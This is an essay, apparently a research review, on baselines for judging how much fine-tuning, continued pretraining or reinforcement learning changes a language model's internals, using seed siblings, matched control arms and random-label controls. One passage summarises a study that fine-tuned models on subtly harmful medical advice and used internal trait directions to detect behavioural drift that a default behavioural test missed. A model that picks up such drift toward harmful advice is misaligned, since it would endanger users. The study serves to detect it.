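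Adaptation in that study took just a few updates, and ordinary fine-tuning takes many more, but the distance between pretraining seeds is the wrong baseline for both. A training stage has clearly changed a model a lot if the model ends up further from its parent than two pretraining seeds are from each other. We would expect the model to end up closer than that, though, and then the comparison shows almost nothing about how much the stage changed it.

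### Three sources of variation in one study

Merchant and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining three times, fine-tuned each copy on three tasks and averaged the results. On sentences from Wikipedia, the depth of the changes varied by task. The model fine-tuned on the inference task still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original in the second-to-last layer. The model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage stayed close to the original through layer 7, then dropped steeply. The model fine-tuned on dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words) began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

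Variation between seeds probably does not explain such a large contrast, because the 0.84 varied by only 0.02 between the three copies. But the parsing model also trained for 20 passes through its data, whereas BERT models usually get only a few, so some of the deeper change could come from longer training. Running more seeds would not reveal this, because every run would be equally long.

To measure how much linguistic information each model retained, Merchant and colleagues also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict labels such as parts of speech from the model's activations. They scored the probes from 0 to 100. The scores varied by about 0.5 points across retrained probes, 0.7 across repeated fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, and 1.0 across repeated pretraining runs. Each figure presumably includes the ones before it, since scoring any model requires training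 a probe.

The effect of fine-tuning should be compared with the figure of 0.7. Merchant and colleagues describe the changes in their probe scores as comparable to it, and conclude that most linguistic information survives. That description is fair for the inference model, where six of the eight scores moved by less than 0.7, but less so for the other two models. After training on questions, the score for semantic roles (who did what to whom) fell by 2.9 points, and after training on parsing, the score for labelling phrases rose by 4.35. Of the 24 changes they report, 11 are larger than 0.7 and 8 are larger than 1.0. These changes are small next to a score of 80 or 90, so the information does survive, but several are too large to attribute to the seed.

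### Splitting a change into shared and run-specific parts

Sibling runs can also show how much of a change is repeatable. Write $B$ for the base model and $F_1$ and $F_2$ for two siblings, each as one long vector. The vector can hold the weights, or the activations at one layer on a fixed set of tokens. Suppose every run makes the same change $S$ and adds a change $R_k$ of its own:

$$F_k-B=S+R_k.$$

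Suppose also that the run-specific parts average to zero over seeds and are independent of each other, and let $\rho^2$ be their average squared length. A sibling's distance from the base then includes both parts. In the distance between two siblings, $S$ cancels and two run-specific parts remain:

$$\mathbb E\,d(B,F)^2=\lVert S\rVert^2+\rho^2,\qquad \mathbb E\,d(F_1,F_2)^2=2\rho^2.$$

Solving for the share of the squared change that is common to all runs gives

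$$\text{shared fraction}=\frac{\lVert S\rVert^2}{\lVert S\rVert^2+\rho^2}=1-\frac{d(F_1,F_2)^2}{2\,d(B,F)^2}.$$

If both siblings moved equally far from the base, this quantity equals the cosine between their changes. For weights, researchers already report this cosine between updates. Two siblings are enough to compute the quantity, but a statistical test needs more.

If two siblings are as far from each other as each is from the base, the formula gives a shared fraction of 0.5, so half of the squared change is repeatable. Forgetting the factor of 2 would make the whole change look like random variation. If the changes were purely random, the siblings would be about 1.41 times as far from each other as from the base.

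CKA and RSA are similarities rather than distances, but the formula can be adapted to them, because CKA is a cosine between two lists of numbers and RSA (in its Pearson form) a correlation. Once one has scaled the lists to length 1, and centred them for RSA, the squared distance between two lists with similarity $s$ is $2(1-s)$. Hence

$$\text{shared fraction}=1-\frac{1-s(F_1,F_2)}{2\,\big(1-s(B,F)\big)}.$$

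For BERT, $s(B,F)$ is 0.84. If two siblings had a similarity of 0.96 to each other, the shared fraction would be 0.875. It would be 0.5 at a similarity of 0.84, and zero at 0.68. One could measure the actual similarity on 100 BERTs that Ding and colleagues used for another purpose, all fine-tuned on the same inference task from one pretrained model.

With CKA, this version can overstate the shared fraction. Random noise in the activations makes every token's vector longer, which raises the diagonal of the matrix of dot products. This happens in every run, so it looks like a shared change even though the noise itself differs between runs. The variant of CKA that leaves out the diagonal largely avoids this.

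Variation between runs also depends on what the seed controls. Fine-tuning BERT for classification adds an output layer with random starting weights, so runs with different seeds differ in those weights as well as in the order of the examples. A language model that needs no new layer may differ between runs only in example order. If a researcher fixes that order too, any effect it has on the network will count as shared across runs.

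Even a high shared fraction does not show that the task caused the change. For example, many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step in every sibling, whatever the training data.

### Adapters with different weights and similar features

The shared fraction can be close to 0 for the weights and close to 1 for the activations of the same models. Ying, Sun and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, a model with about 32 billion weights, to predict brain scans of people watching *Friends* and several films (*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, 2026). They ran the same training with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of runs.

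They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable update

$$\Delta W = CA,$$

where $A$ has only a few rows and $C$ equally few columns, in this case 16. (Most papers call the matrix $C$ by the letter $B$, which here stands for the base model.) $A$ reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers, and $C$ turns these into a change in the layer's output. In this study, the adapters had 8.9 million trainable weights in total.

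The distance between two siblings' weight updates was 1.396 times the updates' length. The formula therefore gives a cosine of $1-1.396^2/2=0.026$, which matches the value Ying and colleagues measured and means the updates were nearly orthogonal. The changes in activations agreed much more closely, and their agreement increased with depth. The last column of the table is calculated from the cosines, assuming the two changes are equally long.

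| What changed | Cosine between two siblings' changes | Distance between siblings, as a multiple of their distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 | 1.40 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 | 1.30 |
| Activations after layer 1 | 0.355 | 1.14 |
| Activations after layer 16 | 0.595 | 0.90 |
| Activations after layer 32 | 0.860 | 0.53 |

The weights disagree because of how LoRA works. $A$ starts with random values and changes little during training, while $C$ starts at zero. Each run can therefore respond to only 16 directions of the input, and the seed picks them. Suppose two runs received exactly the same gradient $G$ at the start. Their first updates would be proportional to $GA_1^{\top}A_1$ and $GA_2^{\top}A_2$, which is the same gradient restricted to two different random sets of directions. The expected cosine between these updates is roughly

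$$\frac{r}{d},$$

where $r$ is the number of directions and $d$ the number of inputs to the matrix. With 16 directions and 2,048 inputs, this is about 0.008. Two runs could thus learn precisely the same thing and still have nearly orthogonal updates.

It is less clear why the activations agree so well. Independent noise that partly averages out with depth does not explain it. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of such noise to the first layer, it predicted an agreement of 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but they measured 0.43 to 0.54. The training objective probably plays a role. The part of the model that predicts brain activity takes the activations after layer 32 as input, so training pushes all runs towards activations there that predict it well. Agreement peaks at that layer and falls to between 0.74 and 0.82 over the 16 frozen layers above it.

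Near-zero cosines between LoRA updates are therefore weak evidence that two training stages taught a model different things. If two runs of the *same* stage have a cosine of 0.026, one would expect a cosine of 0.02 between a mathematics stage and a chemistry stage even if both had taught the model the same thing. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing adapters by their activations. One could also give both runs the same starting $A$, which would remove this source of disagreement.

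### Whether differences between seeds are harmless

With either seed baseline, it is easy to assume that whatever varies with the seed is noise. This was true for the brain-scan models. The run-specific part of a prediction was about a tenth as large as the prediction itself, and its correlation with the recorded brain activity was −0.003, so averaging over seeds removed it without losing useful information about the brain.

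The 100 fine-tuned BERTs are a counterexample. They performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but Ding and colleagues found that their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of misleading sentence pairs. In these pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, so a model that relies on shared words gets them wrong. The models varied this much even though they all came from the same pretrained network and the same training data.

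Ding and colleagues tested whether models that were internally further from the most accurate model also differed more from it in accuracy on the misleading pairs. They computed the distances on ordinary sentences, yet the rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Some of the distance between siblings therefore reflected a real difference in how the models handled the task.

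This result did not hold for a second set of smaller BERTs, which varied in both pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed. On two other difficult tests, none of the correlations exceeded 0.25. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on these tests, or that it is harder to account for both kinds of seed at once.

The pretraining seed can matter even more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to learn the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines connecting four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities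 were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Most models did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, so neither the loss nor ordinary test accuracy showed which models would generalise to the mixed examples.

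To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park picked 43 of the pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each ten times. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in generalisation. In a smaller experiment with seven models and fourteen fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9%, but they had chosen those seven to cover the whole range from bad to excellent, which inflates the figure. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models in the middle of the range, one of which scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on that seed.

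An intervention by Yang and Park suggests that the networks' internal representations cause these differences. They took two models that generalised badly and trained them further on ordinary pretraining text, while pulling their layer-5 activations towards those of one of the best models, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. When they instead trained the two models to imitate the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at 0.07.

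The distance between pretraining seeds is a poor threshold for judging whether a change to a network matters. Two models pretrained with different seeds can have almost the same loss and give the same answers to most questions, yet differ internally in ways that determine what they can learn later. A fine-tuning stage that changes a network by less than the distance between seeds could therefore still change something important.

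The pretraining seed also affects how much fine-tuning changes a model. Across 276 of the models, those whose weights moved further during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse, with a correlation of −0.40. In the layers up to the fifth, the weights of models that generalised well moved 5 to 15% less than is typical. Sibling runs from a single base model show how reliably a training stage changes that model, but they don't show how much larger or smaller the change might have been with another pretraining seed.

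These are tiny models in an artificial world, and the effect may be weaker in large language models, which see far more varied data. In general, though, the shared fraction measures how repeatable a change is, and a change can be important without being repeatable. Researchers studying what a training method does can reasonably set aside the run-specific part, but anyone checking a particular model before release cannot, because users will get that model and not the average over seeds.

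### Ten seeds at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs, more than most research groups can afford, for each of the five smaller sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It adds 45 runs to the five that already existed and includes 154 checkpoints for each run.

With these models, researchers can compute a pretraining-seed baseline for any similarity score, at any point in training, without pretraining their own models. They can also fine-tune each of the ten models several times to measure both kinds of seed variation in the same experiment.

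Yang and Park used these models to test whether their results apply to real language models. They fine-tuned the ten versions at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, on facts about invented people and places, then asked questions that required combining two facts. On people for whom the models had not practised such questions, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones. Yang and Park then pulled the worst of the smaller models towards the layer-10 activations of a better one, which raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. When they pulled it towards its own original activations as a control, its accuracy was 0.26.

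van der Wal and colleagues themselves found that pretraining is largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy at similar times, whatever their seed. Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical answers, and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four options, if models picked each option equally often, this would mean giving the same answer about 62% of the time.

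Agreement was higher earlier in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were defaulting to the same wrong answers at this stage. High agreement between seeds may therefore reflect how little the models have learned.

In two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, loss spiked during training and accuracy dropped suddenly. At least one of these outliers appears in 17 of the 45 possible pairs of models. If the outliers are also unusual internally, a baseline that averages the distance between seeds will be too large, and real changes will look smaller than the variation between seeds. It is safer to check the loss curves first and to report the median, or all 45 distances.

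In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for several linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between the directions the probes used. The angle fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. It is not a seed baseline, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself rather than with a model trained from a different seed. The drift between checkpoints roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Both peaked at the same time and then declined together, although the kind of text and the objective stayed the same throughout.

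## Continued pretraining on the same amount of text

Comparing sibling runs can't reveal the drift that any further training causes, because every sibling drifts in the same way. Measuring this drift requires a control run that continues pretraining the original model on as much text as the new stage used.

### Building the control arm

Two runs start from the same base model. One is the training stage being studied, and the other continues the pretraining objective on text from the pretraining corpus, preferably text the model hasn't seen. Both use the same token count, step count, batch size, learning rate at each step, optimiser state and sequence length. Researchers then compare both resulting models with the base.

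Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, used this kind of control to study midtraining, a phase that mixes specialised text into ordinary pretraining text. Their control models continued training on C4, a corpus of web pages, for the same number of tokens, with all other details identical. They then fine-tuned all the models on Python code. At the largest size, one billion weights, the control had a final loss of 2.174. The loss was 1.888 when the midtraining text included 20% code, but 2.174 or 2.175 when it included mathematics, instructions or better web pages instead. The gain on this task therefore came from the code rather than from changing the mix of text.

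Matching was easy there because the change of text happened inside a single pretraining run. Fine-tuning usually has its own batch size, learning rate and format, and the control arm should use the same ones where possible, because matching the number of tokens is not enough. An instruction dataset of 20 million tokens gives 625 steps in batches of 32,000 tokens, but only about 10 in Pythia's pretraining batches of 2.1 million tokens. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient, so the length of a step depends mostly on the learning rate. At equal learning rates, 625 steps would move the weights roughly 8 times as far as 10 steps if successive steps point in random directions, and roughly 60 times as far if they all point the same way.

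"The same number of tokens" can mean tokens read or tokens that count toward the loss. Pretraining computes the loss on every token, while instruction tuning often computes it only on the answers. If answers are a third of the text, a control matched on tokens read is trained on three times as many predictions as the instruction-tuned model.

The two runs also need the same starting checkpoint, because a model's response to fine-tuning depends on how long it has been pretrained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 30-million-weight model at a fixed learning rate. The resulting change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, grew steadily with the length of pretraining.

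### Mismatches that move the model

The learning rate probably causes the most trouble. By the end of pretraining it has usually decayed to a fraction of its peak, often a tenth, and many later stages raise it again. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the effect of this increase without changing the kind of data. It trained a model on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile, the same collection of English documents as before, and raised the learning rate at the start. The loss rose at first and fell only later.

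Raising the learning rate while switching to SlimPajama, another large English corpus, had a similar effect, which suggests that new text is not the only cause of such a rise. If the control stays at its low final rate, a researcher would attribute the whole rise to the new corpus. But if fine-tuning uses a small learning rate and the control returns to the pretraining peak, the control changes too much and a real effect looks ordinary.

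The length of the warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises, seems to matter less. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) predicts that it has little influence on the final loss, which agrees with earlier experiments. But two models with equal losses can still differ internally, so matching the warm-up as well is safer.

Adam also has a memory. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With an empty memory this ratio is plus or minus 1 for every weight, so the first step has the full size of the learning rate. With a full memory, random gradients partly cancel. For pure noise and the common averaging constant $\beta_1=0.9$, the typical ratio is

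$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}\approx 0.23,$$

and the first step after a reset is about four times as long as a normal one. If one arm keeps its optimiser state and the other starts afresh, they differ before the data have had any say.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) avoids this problem by resuming from saved optimiser states, without a warm-up. It continues pretraining for 100 steps, or 209.7 million tokens, and alters a small share of the text. Altering 0.001% of the text, about 2,100 tokens, generally had no measurable effect on behaviour, while altering larger shares had increasingly strong effects. Few control arms are matched this closely. For public models released without an optimiser state, the best option is to start both arms with an empty one.

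Many developers don't publish their pretraining text either, and a substitute corpus introduces a distribution shift. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), the loss of a 405-million-weight model on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 after training moved from the Pile to SlimPajama, and to 3.56 after a move to German text. These runs were very long, at 300 and 200 billion tokens, and also raised the learning rate again, so a short control arm at a steady rate would probably drift less. Even so, a control on unfamiliar text includes some of the distribution shift it is meant to exclude, making the baseline too high.

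### A null fine-tune that made the model worse

Even a little more of the same training can change a model, so a control arm is useful. *Train the Sampler You Run* (Najafgholizadeh, 2026) found this in a small diffusion language model with 110 million weights, which fills in several masked tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. The study compared several ways of fine-tuning the model. One of them, the "null fine-tune", just continued training on the model's own objective, with text split as in its pretraining. It took 5,760 steps and used less than 0.02% of the pretraining compute.

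Two other language models then scored the text that each version generated by how well they could predict it, with the versions compared at equal variety. The null fine-tune's text scored 0.18 to 0.43 nats per token worse than the untouched model's, which means the scoring models gave its tokens 16 to 35% less probability on average.

The cause is not settled. The null fine-tune used batches of 8 sequences, compared with 512 in pretraining, and a new warm-up and decay. In a closely related arm, cutting the learning rate to a tenth did not repair the damage, and neither did averaging the weights over time. Sequence format made a large difference. When Najafgholizadeh cut the text so that every window began and ended with an end-of-text marker, the loss in quality shrank to between 0.04 and 0.10. Oddly, the original pretraining did not use this format.

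On the original windows, the study's new training method beat the untouched model by 0.31 to 0.50 nats per token on average, but it beat the null fine-tune by 0.53 to 0.86. Comparing it only with the untouched model would have understated the effect of the new objective. These figures measure output quality, and the study did not measure how far the internals moved. One can't be inferred from the other, because a model could write worse text after a small internal change or equally good text after a big one.

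### Subtracting one distance from another

Quality scores and losses are single numbers, so one can subtract them. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the loss after a change of corpus into the loss curve that the old training would have followed and a term for the shift in data. With a constant learning rate, the data-shift term was nearly the same whichever checkpoint the change started from.

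Distances between networks are harder, because each has a direction as well as a length. Write $B$ for the base model, $C$ for the continued one and $F$ for the fine-tuned one. Suppose $d(B,C)=3$ and $d(B,F)=5$. The difference of 2 might suggest that 2 units of change belong to fine-tuning and the other 3 to training in general. But $F$ could lie anywhere from 2 to 8 units away from $C$. The third distance gives the angle between the two changes:

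$$\cos\varphi=\frac{d(B,C)^2+d(B,F)^2-d(C,F)^2}{2\,d(B,C)\,d(B,F)}.$$

| $d(C,F)$ | $\cos\varphi$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Fine-tuning went the same way as continued pretraining, only further |
| 4 | 0.6 | Fine-tuning made the whole continued-pretraining change, plus 4 units at a right angle to it |
| 5.8 | 0 | The two changes have no direction in common |
| 8 | −1 | They point in opposite directions |

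Two models can be the same distance from the base model and still differ from each other. If both are 5 units from it, they may be identical or as much as 10 units apart.

For CKA and RSA, one can replace each squared distance with $2(1-s)$, as for sibling runs. For example, the score between BERT and its fine-tuned version is 0.84. If continued pretraining had given 0.90, and the continued and fine-tuned models had a similarity of 0.94 to each other, the cosine between their changes would be 0.79, and most of what fine-tuning did would have been ordinary drift. If their similarity were 0.74 instead, the cosine would be 0. The before-and-after scores of 0.84 and 0.90 are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to distinguish them.

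Some of the distance between $C$ and $F$ comes from chance, since the runs train on different examples. The distance between $C$ and a second continued run with another seed shows how much. If $d(C,F)$ is no larger than that distance, the score does not detect any change specific to fine-tuning.

### What to match in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, and there is no obvious amount of text to match. Matching the number of generated tokens is possible, but each token carries much less information than in pretraining, because the reward is for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. Some algorithms also score each answer against others to the same question. If all of them are right, or all wrong, thousands of tokens contribute no gradient from the reward.

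Matching optimiser steps, with the same learning rate and batch size, seems a better default. This baseline estimates what the same number of updates would have done under the old objective. Adam rescales updates, so the two runs will often take steps of similar length, though those steps add up to less movement when the gradients keep changing direction.

A third option is to stop the control once its weights have moved as far from the base as those of the real run. The two runs then can't be compared on how far their weights moved, only on whether the same amount of movement changes the activations more in one run than in the other, or in different layers. That comparison can be interesting, but it can't support a claim that reinforcement learning changes a model less than pretraining does. To test that claim, a study should train both runs for the same number of steps.

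Using the model's own text in the control, with ordinary next-token prediction, doesn't solve the problem. If the model samples from its own probabilities without any adjustment, the expected gradient on that text is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)=0.$$

When the samples are fresh at every step, the data in such an arm doesn't push the model in any consistent direction. The arm mostly measures how far noise and weight decay move the model, so it is a useful lower bound but a much weaker control than training on real pretraining text.

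### Holding the amount fixed and varying the content

The control can also be a fine-tuning run of the same length and format that differs in only one ingredient. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The runs with no harmful advice serve as the control because they include every effect of medical fine-tuning except those of the harmful advice.

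The study also includes a null test that compares two sets of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero, and it was. This test accounts for randomness in the answers and the judging, but not in training, which would require sibling runs.

Harmful advice shifted behaviour far more than correct advice. Kaplan also measured the models' activations along directions associated with particular traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, both these measurements and bad behaviour increased with the share of harmful data. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the measurements also increased, but its answers resembled those of the correct-advice model until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the share grew. The amount of training was constant, so it cannot explain these trends. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal measurements detected a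 change that the default behavioural test missed.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, applied the same idea to a model's input. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the question, which makes it five to eight times as long. Some of the resulting change in activations must come from length alone. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with equally long random text and subtracted:

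$$\text{content delta}=\big[1-\cos(h_0,h_{\text{examples}})\big]-\big[1-\cos(h_0,h_{\text{random}})\big],$$

where $h_0$ is the activation vector without examples. In Llama 3.3 70B, random text produced a shift of 0.252 out of a total of 0.319, or 79%. In Granite 8B, it produced 0.087 out of 0.610, or 14%. The raw shifts alone would have suggested that examples had a substantial effect on both.

The study's larger claim has weaker support. It reports that raw shift hardly predicts how much examples improve accuracy on news classification (a correlation of 0.20), while content delta predicts it fairly well (0.65). But only the second figure is a rank correlation. Calculating a rank correlation for raw shift from the study's table gives about 0.4, so content delta's advantage is smaller than it looks. The comparison also uses only ten models.

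Content delta also subtracts one distance from another without comparing the directions of the shifts. It would be zero if random text and real examples shifted the activations equally far, even in unrelated directions. Measuring the similarity between $h_{\text{examples}}$ and $h_{\text{random}}$ would show whether the directions differ. Random text is also odd as well as long, as Ovcharov acknowledges, so some of the 79% may be a reaction to gibberish. Ordinary text on an unrelated subject would be a milder control.

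### Internal similarity scores

Few studies have used a matched training arm to interpret an internal similarity score. The closest is probably *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026). Touchent and de la Clergerie adapted ModernBERT-type models, which read a whole text at once, to medical text. The control arm kept the original objective of guessing masked words, while the other arm switched to predicting the next word for most of the training and then switched back. Both arms used the same data, compute and schedule.

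In the smaller French model, the two arms ended with an average CKA of 0.435, a divergence of 56.5%. Two control runs with different seeds diverged by 49.7%, although they trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in which words were masked and in dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). On average, changing the objective added little to the divergence that chance alone produced.

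The layers differed sharply, which the average doesn't show. In the lowest eight of the 22 layers, the arms diverged from each other 5 to 44 times as much as seeds did. In the middle and upper layers, they diverged about as much as seeds did. These middle and upper layers had also moved far from the starting checkpoint in both arms, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have drawn attention to the wrong part of the network.

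Touchent and de la Clergerie then tested whether the low layers mattered by freezing them during the detour. The model with the detour scored 61.6 on medical tasks, and the control scored 58.9. Freezing the lowest eight layers reduced the score to 59.3, while freezing seven middle layers reduced it only to 61.2. The improvement therefore depended mostly on the low layers, which had also stood out against the control.

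This design isolates the effect of the training objective. It can't show how much the medical text affected either arm, because both trained on it. Measuring that would require a third arm trained with masked words on general French text.

Liu and colleagues varied the text and kept the objective fixed. They used CKA to compare models midtrained with and without code, before and after fine-tuning on code. The final layer changed less during fine-tuning if the model had seen code in midtraining. They did not include the checkpoint at which midtraining began, so the comparison doesn't show how much midtraining changed either model. No published study seems to measure all three distances, $d(B,C)$, $d(B,F)$ and $d(C,F)$, for instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

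Open checkpoints could supply part of what is missing with almost no extra compute. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) already uses them this way for a different purpose, treating Pythia's checkpoint at step 120,000 as a further-trained version of the one at step 100,000. For internal scores, one could fine-tune the checkpoint at step 133,000 instead of the final one at 143,000. The ten later checkpoints would then be continued-pretraining baselines of different lengths, trained with the original data, schedule and optimiser state. One could do this for each pretraining seed in the models that van der Wal and colleagues released.

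These free arms are coarse because neighbouring checkpoints late in training are 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart. That is about a hundred times the 20 million tokens in the instruction dataset. The arms also use pretraining's batch size and learning rate, so they show how far the model would have drifted if pretraining had continued. Training on old text with the fine-tuning settings might change the model by a different amount. The comparison is still informative if fine-tuning changes the model much more than the next 2.1 billion tokens of pretraining do. For a smaller change, a researcher would have to run the matched arm, which for 20 million tokens takes about as much compute as the fine-tuning itself.

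## Training on random labels or random rewards

Training on random labels helps separate what a model learns from the labels from the effects of fine-tuning's new text, format and objective, which a control matched on tokens can't do. For this control, the researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, then runs the same fine-tuning on the same inputs for the same number of steps. Each label stays as common as before but is no longer related to its input. If the answers are whole sentences, each question gets another question's answer.

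Shuffling the labels leaves some correct by chance, about a tenth of them if there are ten equally common labels and half if there are two. Flipping a random 40% of the labels in a two-way task therefore produces about as many wrong labels as replacing 80% of them with coin tosses. Flipping all of them would be useless as a control, because the inputs would still predict the labels, only in reverse.

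### Random labels in image classifiers

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, proposed this control because a CKA value is hard to judge on its own. They also made the randomness adjustable. With $D$ classes numbered from 0 to $D-1$, an original label $y$ becomes

$$y_d=(y+Y)\bmod D,$$

where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$, each equally likely. At $d=0$ the labels stay as they were, and at $d=D-1$ they are completely random. With ten classes and $d=4$, an image of class 3 gets one of the labels 3 to 7, so its label still narrows the class down to five candidates.

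Their network was small, with four blocks and an output layer. Each block had a 3×3 convolution with 64 filters, batch normalisation, a ReLU and a pooling step. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and SVHN, a set of digits from house numbers, and repeated every run with five seeds. (Some digits are more common than others in SVHN. Full randomness under this formula makes them all equally common, whereas a plain shuffle would keep their frequencies.)

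When the networks started from random weights, randomizing more of the labels led to less change, especially in the early layers. Given enough training, the networks still fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones. Only the last layer had to change much when there were few examples, but the change reached earlier layers as the number of examples grew.

The order reversed when training started from pretrained weights. Goerttler and Obermayer pretrained networks on the CIFAR-10 training set, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 images from its test set and kept another 5,000 for testing. Fine-tuning on true labels hardly changed the early layers, but random labels changed them a lot, and the more random the labels were, the more the layers changed. Fine-tuning on the same number of SVHN images gave the same pattern.

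After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the network's activations were closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pretrained one. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that it had unlearned structure it couldn't use. This is plausible, since a pretrained network gives similar activations to two photographs of cats, which makes it harder to memorise "truck" for one and "frog" for the other. However, they compared the network only with its own starting weights. Comparing it with a fresh set of random weights too would show whether it had moved back towards its own starting point or just become more like untrained networks in general.

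### Why random labels are not a floor

Suppose fine-tuning on true labels leaves a layer with a CKA of 0.90 to the base model, while fine-tuning on random labels lowers it to 0.60. The true-label run may have taught the model a great deal while changing the layer little, because the base model's features already suited the task. Using 0.60 as the null baseline would make that run seem to have done nothing of interest. Random-label training measures how much the layer changes when the model has to memorise labels, and a real fine-tuning run can avoid most of that change.

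Another of Goerttler and Obermayer's experiments shows this. They shifted every CIFAR-10 label by the same number, so that all images of one category got the label of another. The pretrained network had to relearn all ten labels, yet its early layers changed much less than when it was trained on random labels.

The comparison is more useful when a training stage changes a layer more than memorising the same examples with random labels does, because memorisation alone can't explain a change that large. The angle between the two changes, calculated from three distances as for continued pretraining, shows how much of the real change also occurs when the labels are random.

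Even then, the shared part may include useful structure learned from the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) showed that training on random labels aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of the data. Image classifiers pretrained on random labels then learned new data faster than classifiers starting from scratch, even after accounting for the scale of the weights. This doesn't contradict the unlearning result, because a network that starts from scratch has no useful structure to lose. But subtracting the random-label change would also remove whatever the model learned from the inputs alone.

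### Controls that need less memorising

One remedy is to stop training the control when its loss reaches that of a model that always predicts the label frequencies. With ten equally common labels, this loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and a model can get below it on random labels only by memorising. Training the control to the same loss as the real run makes the problem worse, because the control must memorise more to reach it.

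The control may reach that loss after very few steps, in which case the two runs differ in length. One could instead draw new random labels on every pass through the data, so that the network has no fixed labels to memorise however long the run lasts. But the gradients never settle in such a run, so it includes more random movement than ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers can also control how surprising the labels are. If the base model gives the true label a probability of 99%, that label has a loss of 0.01, while any wrong label has a loss of at least 4.6. Shuffling the labels therefore turns easy examples into very hard ones. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this by using examples on which the base model was undecided.

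They began with a small Qwen model and a "teacher", a copy of it with extra training on code. They had the teacher choose between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", in prompts unrelated to programming. They kept only prompts where the base model's preference was within two percentage points of even, so its loss on either word, counting only those two options, was about 0.69. A fresh copy of the base model trained on 5,664 of the teacher's choices became better at programming. The table compares its score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, with those of several controls.

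| Labels used in training | Score | Difference from the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's choices | 51.22% | |
| The same, shuffled within bins of similar difficulty | 45.88% | 5.34 points |
| The same, shuffled across all prompts | 46.19% | 5.03 points |
| The base model's own choices | 46.65% | 4.57 points |
| No training | 43.29% | 7.93 points |

The strictest control, the shuffle within bins, keeps the same words overall and the same number of disagreements with the base model in each bin. The model trained on this control still scored 2.6 points above the untrained model, so about a third of the apparent gain of 7.9 points did not depend on which word was paired with which prompt. The remaining difference of 5.34 points has a 95% interval from 1.22 to 9.60, which is too wide to say whether the controls differ from each other.

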